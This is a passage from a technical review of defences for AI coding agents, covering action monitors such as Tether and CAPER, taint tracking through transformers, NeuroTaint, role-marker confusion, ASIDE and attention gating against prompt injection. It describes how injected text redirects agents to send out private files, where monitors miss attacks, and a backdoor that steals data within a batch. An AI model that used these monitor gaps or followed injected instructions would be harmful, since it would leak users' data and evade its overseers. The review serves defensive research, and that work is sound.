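Most of Tether's advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest, where default auto mode missed 26 of 199 attacks and blocked 35 per cent of harmless runs. On LinuxArena, auto mode with Tether's policy caught 143 of 145 attacks and blocked 1.7 per cent of harmless runs, while Tether blocked 5.0 per cent.

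Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 involved changes to protected files that were not requested in the task, such as those made while installing software. Another 7 involved undeclared hosts, and 17 involved reading confidential files, often through a broad search. In the first two groups, the monitor correctly applied a strict policy, and a real product could ask the user instead of refusing.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can model every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs they could not replay, runs with background processes or database queries, and attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as adding malicious code to a file the agent is allowed to edit. Of the runs they could replay, 28.2 per cent on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent on LinuxArena required a judgement about content, which no policy of this kind can provide. Another 36.3 and 71.5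 per cent, respectively, used background processes or databases. Tether can detect these and refuse them outright, but they do not report how many harmless runs that would block.

A language model proposed the policy's rules, the researchers tested them on benchmark runs, and the model revised them until they satisfied the invariants without blocking too much harmless work. This is a sensible way to develop a policy, but it means the 4.7 per cent figure may be too optimistic for tasks that weren't used in the revisions.

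Even 4.7 per cent could be a lot in practice, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 runs are attacks and that Tether blocks all of them. It would also block about 465 harmless runs, so about 98 per cent of its interventions would be false alarms.

Recorded runs also can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies. Under the strictest, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167 per cent. Blocked agents tended to continue until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

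### How much the formal rules contributed

Unlike auto mode, Tether observes what a command does and applies fixed rules to the result. The comparison does not show which difference matters more, but CAPER, Wu and colleagues' system, helps to separate them. Like Tether, CAPER runs each command in a disposable environment and traces its system calls, but a language model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether they fit the user's request.

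Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They varied what the model could see:

| Information given to the model | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects the model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
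| The same, with the effects observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The model needed the observed effects to be cautious without also blocking harmless tools. When it had them, it could usually tell harmful tools from harmless ones, even though it had no formal rules. This suggests that much of Tether's advantage over auto mode may come from seeing what commands do. A fairer test of the rules would give a language model the same list of inferred actions that Tether's policy checks.

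A model can also judge some cases that Tether leaves out. In one task, a user asked the agent to update a database, but the project's update command also deletes three tables. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update script.

But CAPER gives no guarantee. On SABER, a separate set of 682 coding tasks, 6.7 per cent still ended in harm with CAPER, compared with 14.8 per cent for auto mode and 19.7 per cent with no approval. Neither test included an attacker who adapted to CAPER, and a model that reads a report may follow instructions an attacker has placed in it. Tether's rules cannot be manipulated in this way, so using Tether and CAPER together might work better than using either alone.

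### What a monitor of single runs cannot enforce

Better tracing would not remove all of Tether's limits. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a single run and stops it before a violation can enforce a policy only if it can recognise the violation from the steps so far. Such policies are safety properties. One example is "never send data to a blocked host", since a run that has done so has broken the policy whatever happens later.

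"Every request eventually gets an answer" does not qualify, because the answer might still come, however long a user has waited. A monitor can enforce the rule only if it has a deadline, as in "every request gets an answer within a minute".

Noninterference fails for a different reason. Take a program with one secret bit and one public output bit, and write each run as (secret, output). Program A chooses its output at random, so it has four possible runs:

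(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1).

Program B prints the secret, so it has only two:

(0, 0), (1, 1).

Every run of program B is also a possible run of program A, even though B reveals everything and A reveals nothing. A monitor that sees only (1, 1) cannot tell which program produced it, so if it allows everything A does, it also allows B's leak. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses the term "hyperproperties" for policies that depend on a whole set of runs, such as a ban on leaks like B's or a limit on the average response time over all runs.

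A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter property. In Schneider's example, a program may not send any message after it has read a file. This is a safety property that keeps the file's contents from leaving in a message, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. The store rule in the earlier proof of noninterference works the same way, so it also stops some harmless programs. A monitor that sees one run at a time therefore cannot avoid some over-blocking, however precise its labels are.

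Tether's broad assumptions stop some implicit flows, although it is not designed to provide noninterference. Suppose a script reads the secret budget and uploads the vendor's own terms only if the budget covers the quote. With a budget of 800, the script tries to upload the terms after reading the budget, so by the inference rules above Tether treats the upload as including the budget and refuses it. With a budget of 600, the script sends nothing. The vendor receives nothing in either case, so it learns nothing about the budget. Sistla and colleagues do not claim this as a general guarantee.

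### The difficulty of writing the policy

Tether's 24 rules come with long lists of protected files, trusted programs and exceptions. Sistla and colleagues compare the work of writing them with that for SELinux, a Linux security system whose practical policies took about five years to develop. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that the papers it covered assume a correct policy and test only whether the monitor enforces it. Tether's seven short invariants help because they are easier to review than 24 rules with exceptions, but someone still has to choose the right invariants.

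Zheng and colleagues studied the policies that software projects already have. They examined 64 popular projects that give coding agents written instructions, and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action:

| What a monitor would need to check | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain changes before making them |
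| The contents of files | 38% | Use one kind of variable declaration and avoid another |
| One event | 29% | Never publish directly to the main version of the code |
| Several events | 16% | Run all the tests before saving a version |

System calls are most useful for the last two groups, which make up less than half of the total. Even in those groups, the instructions rarely contain enough detail to write a rule. For example, a monitor cannot enforce "run all the tests" until someone specifies which command runs them in that project. Outside the first group, 74 per cent of the policies depended on details of the project or the current task, as did 95 per cent of the policies about several events.

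ActPlane therefore lets the agent write some of the rules, since the agent has already read the project and knows the task. It can add restrictions but can't remove any that the user or company set before it started. The operating system's kernel enforces all the rules, and this enforcement slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9 per cent and a demanding software build by up to 8.4 per cent. Sistla and colleagues give no comparable figure for Tether, but say its tracing program slowed their experiments considerably.

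A coding agent running GPT-5.5 turned 607 policies into valid ActPlane rules for about three cents each, but valid rules can still be wrong. In the test with 190 recordings, rules that another model had written missed 23 per cent of the violations, and overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 false alarms. After that model revised its rules once, using the violations they had missed, they missed 5 per cent. The revised rules were tested on the same recordings used to revise them, so new violations might be harder to catch.

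When ActPlane's refusals included the rule the agent had broken and how to comply, the agent corrected itself after 98 per cent of the detected violations, compared with 31 per cent when they included only a generic error message.

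## NeuroTaint and what happens to tags inside a language model

Tether has to treat a search program's output as coming from every file the program opened, whereas word tags could show which file each printed line came from. A language model also reads some words of memory and writes others, but it mixes everything it reads, so a rule that never misses an influence has to mark the whole output as influenced by every input. Tags assigned by such a rule can't show which parts of the email at v6 came from the vendor's document, the internal file or the user.

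### How a transformer mixes its inputs

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer divides its context into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of one, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention combines information from different positions in the text:

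1. The model calculates a score for the current position and for every earlier one.
2. It converts the scores into weights, which are all greater than zero and add up to 1.
3. It multiplies the numbers from each position by that position's weight and adds up the results.

For position *n*, this gives

result(*n*) = *w₁v₁* + *w₂v₂* + … + *wₙvₙ*

where *vⱼ* stands for the numbers from position *j* and *wⱼ* for its weight. Later positions play no part, because the model writes from left to right.

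Suppose two trusted tokens have the values 4 and 2, an untrusted token has the value 10, and their weights are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The weighted sum is 3.28. If an attacker changes the 10 to 20, the sum becomes 3.38. The untrusted token has very little influence on the result, but a taint rule can't record how small that influence is.

### One untrusted token taints everything after it

No published experiment appears to have run a language model on a processor with word tags, but the usual taint rule is enough to derive what would happen. Let *aⱼ* be the label on token *j*. Each multiplication or addition gives its result the join of the labels on its inputs, so after one layer of attention the label at position *n* is

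*a₁* ⊔ *a₂* ⊔ … ⊔ *aₙ*.

Later layers join the same labels again, which doesn't change the result. The model calculates its next token from the numbers at the last position, so that token gets the join of every label in the context. The software then adds the token to the context, and the next token gets the same label. Once a context contains one untrusted token, everything the model writes afterwards is labelled untrusted.

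In the vendor example, every word of the email at v6 gets the label (untrusted, secret), even the user's own address if the model copies it from the request. Tags that name individual documents do no better, because each word's tag would list every document in the context. FIDES's basic planner gets the same result with far less work by putting one label on the whole context.

The model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary code then picks a token, for example by going through the list and recording the position of the highest score so far. That position is a counter, which has no taint. The scores determine only whether the code copies it, so this is an implicit flow. A policy that tracks only explicit flows would lose the taint and treat the model's whole output as trusted. A policy that also uses the program counter's tag would keep the taint and apply it to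 everything. Some code picks the token by arithmetic instead of branches, in which case the explicit rules are enough. Under either policy, the tags don't separate one part of the email from another.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for agent labels in general. Any input token may influence any output token, so labels applied cautiously spread to nearly everything that follows.

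### Keeping contexts apart

The derivation assumes that all the text is in one context. FIDES avoids the problem by sending untrusted text to a separate quarantined model, so the main model's context contains no untrusted text whose tag could spread.

Labels inside the model can help check that separate contexts stay separate. A server often processes several users' requests together in a batch, and a faulty or malicious model design could let one request affect another. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes a software check that numbers each request and labels every value in the model's calculations. To save space, the label records only the lowest and highest numbers among the requests that influenced the value. A value that depends on requests 2 and 5 has the label (2, 5), which shows that the requests have mixed. The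 batch is safe if every output's label contains only its own request's number, such as (2, 2) for request 2.

This very fine-grained tracking works because the correct rule is simple: no influence should pass between requests. That rule doesn't fit within one agent's context, where the document has to influence the summary.

A designer can also separate parts of the model itself. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) builds a transformer from separate expert modules and, to ensure noninterference, restricts which of them can contribute to an answer.

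### Blocking attention between tokens

Another solution is to block attention from some positions to others. Transformers already do this to hide later tokens, by setting the attention score of a forbidden position to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) uses the same method to separate tokens by trust. It assigns each token one of five trust levels, from the system prompt at the top to web content at the bottom, and masks attention between certain levels.

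For integrity, the mask must stop a trusted position from reading an untrusted one. If every layer applies it, the contents of untrusted tokens cannot affect the numbers at trusted positions. This is a real guarantee, and it doesn't depend on what the untrusted text says. However, the designer still has to choose a label for the text the model writes:

| Label on the model's output | What the output can draw on | Consequence |
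|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The user's request only | The model cannot summarise the document |
| Untrusted | The request and the document | The model can summarise the document, but an injection can influence everything it writes |

Gupta gives each generated token the lowest trust level of any token before it, which leads to the second row. So a correct mask has the same limits as separate contexts. The mask also doesn't hide the document's length, which affects the position numbers of any trusted text after the document.

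Gupta's proof has two problems. The mask, as the paper defines it, blocks low-trust positions from reading high-trust ones. That might protect a secret system prompt, but the integrity theorem needs the opposite rule. The proof also requires the mask in every layer, whereas Gupta reports replacing 20 of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B. None of the 346 attacks in the tests succeeded, but this result doesn't replace a valid proof. Responses also took about twice as long.

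### Measuring influence in bits

A third exception is to limit the output to a few bits, as FIDES does with yes/no answers. Most useful outputs are longer, so Štorek and colleagues instead try to measure how much each passage actually influences a free-text answer.

Their method, GIF, makes small changes to a passage's embeddings and calculates how much the probabilities of the next token move. Different changes have different effects, and a list of numbers *λ₁*, *λ₂* and so on describes the model's sensitivity to each independent kind of change. If *τ* sets the size of the changes, the score in bits is

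½ log₂(1 + *τλ₁*) + ½ log₂(1 + *τλ₂*) + …

A passage with a single sensitivity of 3 scores one bit when *τ* is 1, because ½ log₂ 4 = 1. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains an injected instruction to recommend the applicant at a high salary. The injection scores 82 bits, the employer's hiring criteria 27 and the remaining text 16. Plain taint would give the recommendation the same label whatever the scores were.

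Štorek and colleagues proved in Lean that the score does not understate the true flow, apart from an error that becomes negligible as the changes shrink. But an attacker can make a large change, such as replacing a whole sentence, so the 82 bits measure local sensitivity and are not a limit on what the attacker can achieve. The one-bit limit on a yes/no answer does hold whatever the attacker writes.

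The scores are still useful for finding evidence, but the final decision depends on a model's judgement. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen 3 8B, the three passages with the most influence on each action and asked it whether to allow the action. On two prompt-injection benchmarks, it did about as well as GPT-5.5, which read the whole record and cost more than 81 times as much.

### What word tags would cost

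A model stores the results of its attention calculations so that it does not have to repeat them for every new token. This store, the key-value cache, can be much larger than the model. According to Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicKV*, serving eight requests of 128,000 tokens each with Llama 3.1 8B takes 128 gigabytes of cache, eight times the size of the model's weights. Counting in powers of two, as computer memory usually is, each token takes up

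128 GB ÷ (8 × 128K) = 128 KB = 16,384 words of 64 bits.

The model's design gives the same figure. Each of its 32 layers stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, for a total of 131,072 bytes.

The vendor's document of 4,000 characters fills 500 memory words as plain text. At roughly four characters per token, it becomes about 1,000 tokens, which take up more than 16 million words of cache. The extra memory for tags on the full 128-gigabyte cache would depend on the scheme:

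| Tagging scheme | Extra memory |
|---|---|
| A 64-bit tag on every word, as on the PUMP | 128 GB |
| Two bits for every word | 4 GB |
| Gupta's label and cryptographic signature, 33 bytes per token | 33 MB |
| One byte per token | 1 MB |

The low-overhead schemes lose almost no label information. By the derivation above, all the words stored for a token have the same label, except in the first layer, where they depend on that token alone. Labels also never become less restrictive from left to right. With the four labels in the vendor example, the label can change at most twice in a context, so software could record these labels with two position numbers.

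Tagging could also slow the model down. Qiang and colleagues profiled a long request on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models. Attention used 90.5 per cent of the available memory bandwidth but only about 10 per cent of the capacity of the chip's general-purpose cores. Reading a full-size tag with every word of memory would double the traffic when bandwidth is already nearly full, although the PUMP's compression would reduce the increase.

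No GPU or AI chip on sale appears to support provenance tags. *GPUArmor* (2025) adds memory tagging to a simulated Nvidia GPU, but its tags are for memory safety, like Arm's four-bit tags. Taint tracking on GPUs has relied on software. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes a system that adds tracking instructions to a GPU program and skips values that cannot pass taint to memory. The system could also follow data between the GPU and the main processor. A similar tool could run on a language model, but it would still taint everything after the first untrusted token.

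Labelling each token instead of each word does not settle where one label should end and the next begin. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that token boundaries do not show which stretches of text belong together. For example, if a stranger's email quotes a message the user wrote, software has to decide whether to trust the quotation.

### NeuroTaint's estimates of influence

All the methods that guarantee they will not miss an influence either mark too much or restrict what the model can read or write. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, give up the guarantee. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log of a finished run and estimates which sources influenced which actions. It looks for three kinds of flow:

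- **Explicit content propagation:** text from a source appears in an action, possibly reworded or translated. For example, the agent puts the vendor's claims into an email in its own words.
- **Implicit control influence:** the source changes which tool the agent calls, or whether it calls one, but none of the source's text appears in the call.
- **Asynchronous provenance reuse:** the agent saves something from a source and uses it in a later session. In one case, it stores a confidential forecast on the first day and puts the figures in a report on the fourth.

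The last kind can involve either of the others, since a saved note may supply text for a report or only affect the decision to write one. NeuroTaint handles it by storing labels with the agent's notes and restoring the labels when the agent rereads the notes. These labels are part of a graph that connects sources, memory and actions across sessions.

When the log shows a sensitive action, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint checks each source connected to it:

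1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source's text when the agent first read it.
2. It measures how much of the wording in the action also appears, in the same order, in the source.
3. It compares meanings. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and NeuroTaint reports a match if the lists are similar enough.
4. It compares the action with individual passages, in case one relevant paragraph is buried in a long page.
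5. If it finds no match, it tests for influence on the decision.

The last test is counterfactual. A source influenced an action if replacing the source with neutral text would have prevented the action or changed its arguments. Running the agent again with the replacement would test this directly. NeuroTaint instead uses a language model to compare both versions of the history and judge whether the agent would still have made the call. This takes less computation than a rerun, but the result is only one model's prediction of what another would do.

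Even a perfect rerun could miss some influence. Suppose two documents give the same delivery date and the agent adds it to the user's calendar. If NeuroTaint replaces one document, the other still supplies the date, so the calendar call stays the same. Testing the sources one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. A taint rule would mark the call with the tags of both documents.

### Is the TaintBench comparison fair?

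Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, a source is supposed to influence a sensitive action. In the other 200, the source and the action both occur but should be unrelated. The researchers ran the agents on GPT-4.1-mini and compared NeuroTaint with a baseline they built themselves, modeled on FIDES.

They summarised the results with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with every missed flow or false alarm:

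F1 = 2 × flows found ÷ (2 × flows found + false alarms + flows missed).

The last row below adds a detector that flags every scenario:

| Detector | Flows found | Flows missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 108 | 92 | 106 | 0.522 |
| Flag everything | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0.667 |

The baseline scores lower than flagging everything would. This is surprising because FIDES is designed to err on the side of blocking. Its basic planner marks every call as untrusted once the context contains untrusted text, so it should find nearly all the flows and raise many false alarms. Instead, the baseline missed almost half the flows. It flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, which suggests that it did not recognise their tools. Excluding those four would raise its F1 only to 0.578.

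The baseline also missed 23 of the 40 cases of influence on a decision. Cai and colleagues say that FIDES cannot detect these, but under FIDES's rules the label on a call covers everything that may have influenced the decision to make it. The baseline missed 25 of the 30 flows across sessions or agents because it lost its labels when a session ended, whereas the published design of FIDES also labels stored data. These misses therefore reflect the baseline's limitations more than those of FIDES.

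A faithful version of the basic planner would probably score close to the last row. NeuroTaint would still be much better at telling related sources and actions from unrelated ones, which is what the benchmark measures. But FIDES uses labels to decide whether to allow a call, so what matters most is how often a harmful call gets through. F1 gives equal weight to missed flows, which may let an attacker succeed, and false alarms, which interrupt harmless work.

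There are also reasons to be cautious about NeuroTaint's score. It flagged all 14 scenarios in which the action only shared a topic with the source. These were false alarms, because two texts can have similar meanings without one coming from the other. Cai and colleagues report a stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control policies", 0.95 instead of 0.60. If these are the policies for scenarios with no real flow, the stricter threshold would have reduced false alarms. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that test for unsafe actions, the two detectors had almost identical scores.

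NeuroTaint's F1 fell to 0.678 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, though it may not have become worse at finding flows. TaintBench labels a scenario by what is supposed to happen, so if a stronger model ignores the injection, the benchmark counts a missed flow even though none occurred.

NeuroTaint analyzes a run only after it ends, so it could explain the email at v6 but not stop it. It adds about a quarter of a second of processing per run, which is fast enough for routine audits. A company could use it to find which document caused a suspicious payment, or to find a source that a blocking policy had failed to label.

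### Role markers and role confusion

A different approach is to tell the model where each piece of text came from and train it to respond accordingly. Most models already receive markers showing each message's role, and developers train them to follow the user's instructions and treat a tool's output only as information.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent these roles internally. They put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each kind of role marker, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal numbers. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

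The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations. When they put user-written text inside tool markers, the probes still rated it, on average, 76 to 88 per cent likely to be user text, depending on the model. The probability that it was tool text never exceeded 20 per cent. The style of the text affected the model's internal representation more than the marker did.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the researchers varied how they presented the injected text but kept the requested action the same. Attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the injected text scored lowest on the probe's measure of resemblance to user text, and 70 per cent when it scored highest. The study covers four open models of moderate size, and a probe may not capture everything a model uses to identify a role. But it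 shows that a correct marker can have little effect.

### ASIDE and other marks on every token

Role markers appear only at the beginning and end of a message. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead marks every token of data by rotating its embedding 90 degrees. In two dimensions, this would turn (3, 1) into (−1, 3), and the same principle applies to real embeddings, which have thousands of dimensions. The word "send" then has a different embedding in the vendor's document than in the user's request, so the model has information about the word's role from the first layer.

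The rotation is fixed, but the model has to learn that it marks data. Zverev and colleagues trained several models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, rotating the data but not the instructions. They then placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over standard models with the same training.

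The effect on attacks was less consistent. With Llama 2 7B, the success rate of one set of text-based injections fell from 19.0 to 4.8 per cent. The rate for another set barely changed, going from 44.3 to 43.7 per cent, and the rate for a variant of that set rose from 45.3 to 50.2 per cent. The training included no attacks, so these figures measure the effect of the rotation itself. Dedicated safety training might improve the results.

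When Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ASIDE on the agent benchmark AgentDojo in *Heads of Security*, it completed only 10 per cent of the tasks because it often failed to produce usable tool calls. They suspect that training on single questions and answers did not prepare it for longer interactions.

Other designs use the mark to change attention. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) labels each token as coming from the developer, the model, the user or an outside source. The model learns to adjust the attention score for each pair of origins, which strongly reduces attention from its own text to outside text. The paper reports attack success rates near zero on four datasets.

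Shilov and colleagues train a separate set of gates for each attention head, one of the many units that perform attention in parallel. A gate multiplies the weight on untrusted text by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the user's request and an injected instruction. If the gate on untrusted text is 0.1 and the gate on trusted text is 1, the injection's share falls from 50 per cent to

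0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9 per cent.

Other heads can still read the document normally, so the model can summarise it. The researchers trained another model to write injections and improve them by trial and error. Against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the best of these attacks succeeded 97 per cent of the time without the gates and 10 per cent with them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gates cut the rate from 99 to 1 per cent. The gates also roughly tripled the computing power that attackers with access to the model's internal numbers needed to succeed half the time.

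### Why a learned response is not enforcement

In ASIDE and the two attention designs, the surrounding software supplies the mark, so an attacker who controls the vendor's document cannot change it. A hardware tag has the same advantage. But the processor refuses any store that a PUMP rule forbids, whatever the data contains, whereas a model uses the mark on an instruction as one input to a calculation that also includes the attacker's text.

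Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so a gate of 0.01 has the same effect as lowering a score by about 4.6. Raising the text's score by the same amount would cancel the gate, but no finite increase can overcome a score of minus infinity.

Training also gives evidence only about the inputs that someone has tried. It makes a model less likely to follow marked instructions of the kinds in its training data, but nobody can check every document an attacker might write. Low failure rates can also add up. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a chance of

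1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

of succeeding at least once.

A stricter mechanism would need a precise rule to enforce. Zhang and colleagues want outside text to have no "instruction-level influence" on the output while remaining available as information. A hard mask can block all influence from a document, but then the model cannot read it. Nobody has defined instruction-level influence precisely enough for a processor to check it. For example, a sentence saying that invoices must go to a new address may be a fact the user needs or an attempt to redirect a payment, depending on what the agent does with it.

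## A design that joins word tags to tool calls

A language model may not follow a mark on its input, so a rule about an agent's actions has to apply outside the model. Word tags can track data through the agent's ordinary software, and labels can cover the model and its tool calls. The design described here joins the two using published parts, but nobody seems to have built or tested the combination.

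### From incoming words to an outgoing email

The design adds three pieces of trusted software to a processor like the PUMP. They are a tagger, a gateway and a gate, and they work as follows:

1. The tagger gives each incoming word a tag that records whether it is trusted and who may read it.
2. The processor runs the agent's ordinary software and passes the tags on. It also uses the program counter's tag, to catch implicit flows.
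3. The gateway is the only code that can send text to a language model. It joins the tags on every word of the request and keeps the result as the request's label.
4. When the reply arrives, the gateway gives every word of it that label.
5. The gate is the only code that can send email. It checks the tags on the recipient and the body, then sends the message or refuses.

If the agent in the vendor example had a single context, over-tainting would make any recipient untrusted by v6, so the gate would refuse an email to the user as well as the one to the outsider.

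The design therefore borrows the main model and quarantined model from FIDES, and Microsoft's released version could supply that part:

| Step | Tag on the words |
|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | (trusted, anyone) |
| The vendor's document arrives | (untrusted, anyone) |
| The quarantined model returns a summary | (untrusted, anyone) |
| The main model, which sees only the name `#summary`, writes the email call | (trusted, anyone) |
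| The agent's software copies the summary into the body | (untrusted, anyone) |
| The gate finds a trusted recipient who may read the body | Allowed |

So far this design does what FIDES already does in software, but the two differ when the agent's software has a bug. Suppose an error message quotes 40 characters of the vendor's document, and the software adds the message to the main model's request without a label. FIDES would keep treating the context as trusted. In the combined design, the five or six memory words that hold the quotation still have their tags, so the gateway labels the request untrusted and the gate refuses any recipient the main model writes afterwards.

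If the model runs on another company's server, sending it the internal file releases the file to that company. The gateway would also have to check that the company is allowed to read the request.

### Losses inside the agent's software

The first loss occurs because each tag covers a whole word of eight characters. If the software joins the trusted text "Price: " to the vendor's "700 euros", the first word holds "Price: 7", so the trusted part is tagged untrusted along with the vendor's "7".

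Programs also often write one character at a time. If the store rule gives the whole word the new character's tag, the tag for the other seven characters is lost. If the rule joins the old and new tags, an untrusted word stays untrusted even after the program has replaced all eight characters with trusted ones, because the tag doesn't record which characters have been replaced. Starting every field on a new word avoids most of this, but leaves up to seven unused characters per field.

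Some programming languages, including Python, store certain equal strings only once to save memory. Suppose the same email address appears in the user's contacts and in the vendor's document. If the contacts were stored first, the vendor's copy becomes a pointer to words tagged as trusted. The load rule given earlier would still mark the address as untrusted, because the rule includes the pointer's tag. The program found that pointer by looking up untrusted text. But a gate that inspected only the tags in memory would treat the address as trusted, as would a policy that ignores pointer tags to reduce false alarms. If the vendor's document was stored first, the user's contact would look untrusted.

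Parsers cause a different problem because they pass influence through branches. To read the number 700, a parser may compare each character with the digits 0 to 9 and then copy a constant from its own code. The vendor's characters are never copied into the result, so a policy that tracks only explicit flows would treat the number as trusted. A policy that uses the program counter's tag detects the influence, but it also stops the parser when the parser tries to write to trusted memory. The simplest remedy is to let the parser handle one document at a time and write only to memory that already has the document's tag. The program counter's tag must return to its old value when the parser finishes, or the agent's later decisions would become untrusted too.

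Most data from outside arrives encrypted, and decryption combines every word with the same key. Tags from the network connection therefore identify only the connection. One connection to a mail server may deliver messages from the user's manager and from strangers, and all would get the same tag. To separate them, the tagger has to run after decryption and identify each message's sender, which adds the code that reads email to the trusted computing base.

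An outgoing encrypted message depends on a secret key, so the usual taint rules would tag all of it as secret. The gate must therefore check the message before encryption, and the rules need an exception that lets encryption remove the secret tag, as in the CoreGuard demonstration.

### Losses at networks, databases and remote tools

An ordinary network message or database record has no place for a processor's tags. So when the agent saves a note about the vendor and reads it back a week later, the note no longer has the tags that recorded its history.

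*MemLineage* (2026) has the agent's host sign each stored note with the key of whichever user, agent or tool wrote it. The signature shows who wrote the note and that nobody has changed it. This isn't enough to restore a tag, because the host would sign an agent's note in the usual way even if the agent had read the vendor's document. The host would have to include the label in the note before signing it.

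Results from remote tools are harder to tag because someone else runs the tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers describe a tool's behaviour with annotations. It treats these as hints, which an agent's software must not trust by default. A proposal to add trust and sensitivity annotations was still a draft in March 2026. Even if developers adopt it, a label from a remote tool will be only as reliable as the server that sends it. The safe default is for the tagger to mark every remote result as untrusted.

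### Keeping requests apart in the model server

The gateway gives each reply the same label as its request, which is correct only if the model server keeps requests in the same batch separate. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who had taken over the server's software could make one user's reply contain another user's name.

Of published systems, GIFT comes closest to carrying tags through a model. Each user's text is encrypted with that user's own key, so the server's large and frequently changing software handles only encrypted text. A trusted monitor of 5,600 lines decrypts the text just before it enters the GPU. If the server's software gives the wrong owner for a piece of text, decryption fails. Encryption destroys fine tags in the agent's software, but in GIFT it safely carries a coarse label, the text's owner, through code that nobody has to trust.

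On the GPU, the monitor records an owner for each stretch of memory. Before it starts a GPU program, it applies a prepared rule to work out who will own the results, and it refuses to start a program that would mix two users' data. This takes far fewer steps than tracking every number. In one example, a program processes *B* rows of *H* numbers, and each row has one owner. Tracking each number through seven instructions would take 7 × *B* × *H* steps, while GIFT takes 2 × *B* + 1. For 8 rows of 4,096 numbers, GIFT takes 17 steps instead of 229,376.

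GIFT reduced the amount of work a server could handle by at most 4.1 per cent, or by 10.7 per cent in the configuration with the highest overhead, which also protected the data from the server's operator. Developers still have to prepare the rules partly by hand, as Shi and colleagues did for 29 families of GPU program.

Everything within one request has the same owner, so GIFT cannot separate the vendor's text from the user's. But a designer could register the main model's context and the quarantined model's context as separate owners. GIFT's checks would then stop a faulty server from mixing the two contexts, which would support the assumption behind the gateway's labels.

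### One reply, several fields

The gateway gives every field of a tool call the same label. This works poorly for an email, because the recipient matters more than the wording of the body. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents CXI, a system that determines what each field may depend on.

Suppose a coding agent reads an error log that an attacker can edit. The log may contain the name of the file that failed and the word "approved". CXI lets the agent quote the whole log in a comment. Trusted code can also check the file's name and release it for use in the file field of one call. But CXI blocks the log's "approved" from the field that records whether someone has approved the change, because its decision depends on where the text came from and what the field does.

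CXI also records what influenced a choice. The model may copy a tool's name from a trusted list but pick that tool because of the log. A word tag on the copied name would show only the trusted list unless the policy also tracked the decision.

With an open model, CXI can generate each important field separately, from a context that contains only trusted text and values released for that field. This extends the two-model pattern to individual fields. The combined design could do the same by sending a separate request through the gateway for each field. With a model on another company's server, CXI controls the text in each request but cannot observe how the server processes that text.

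Before a call runs, CXI ties the approved fields, the exact effect and a single-use permission to one record of the action. If anything changes after the check, the record no longer matches and the call fails. In 400 coding episodes, no unauthorised field, effect or call got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 produced output that the software could not parse, 61 had no authorisation for the effect, and 35 ran but did not complete the task.

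Someone has to classify every field in advance. The test policies covered 149 fields in 24 kinds of action, and a first audit found 18 problems. In some cases, the policy treated text that could change a program's behaviour as plain data.

### The same bytes with different effects

Sending one email takes many thousands of instructions. The PUMP checks each of them, but no single rule shows that an email is about to be sent. Monitoring system calls, as Tether does, shows the action more clearly but still not its meaning. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) notes that an injected instruction inside a tool's reply is well-formed data, and that writing a file looks legitimate even if its contents come from a poisoned memory. It proposes tying the permissions declared for a tool to the system calls the tool makes, so that both layers check the same action.

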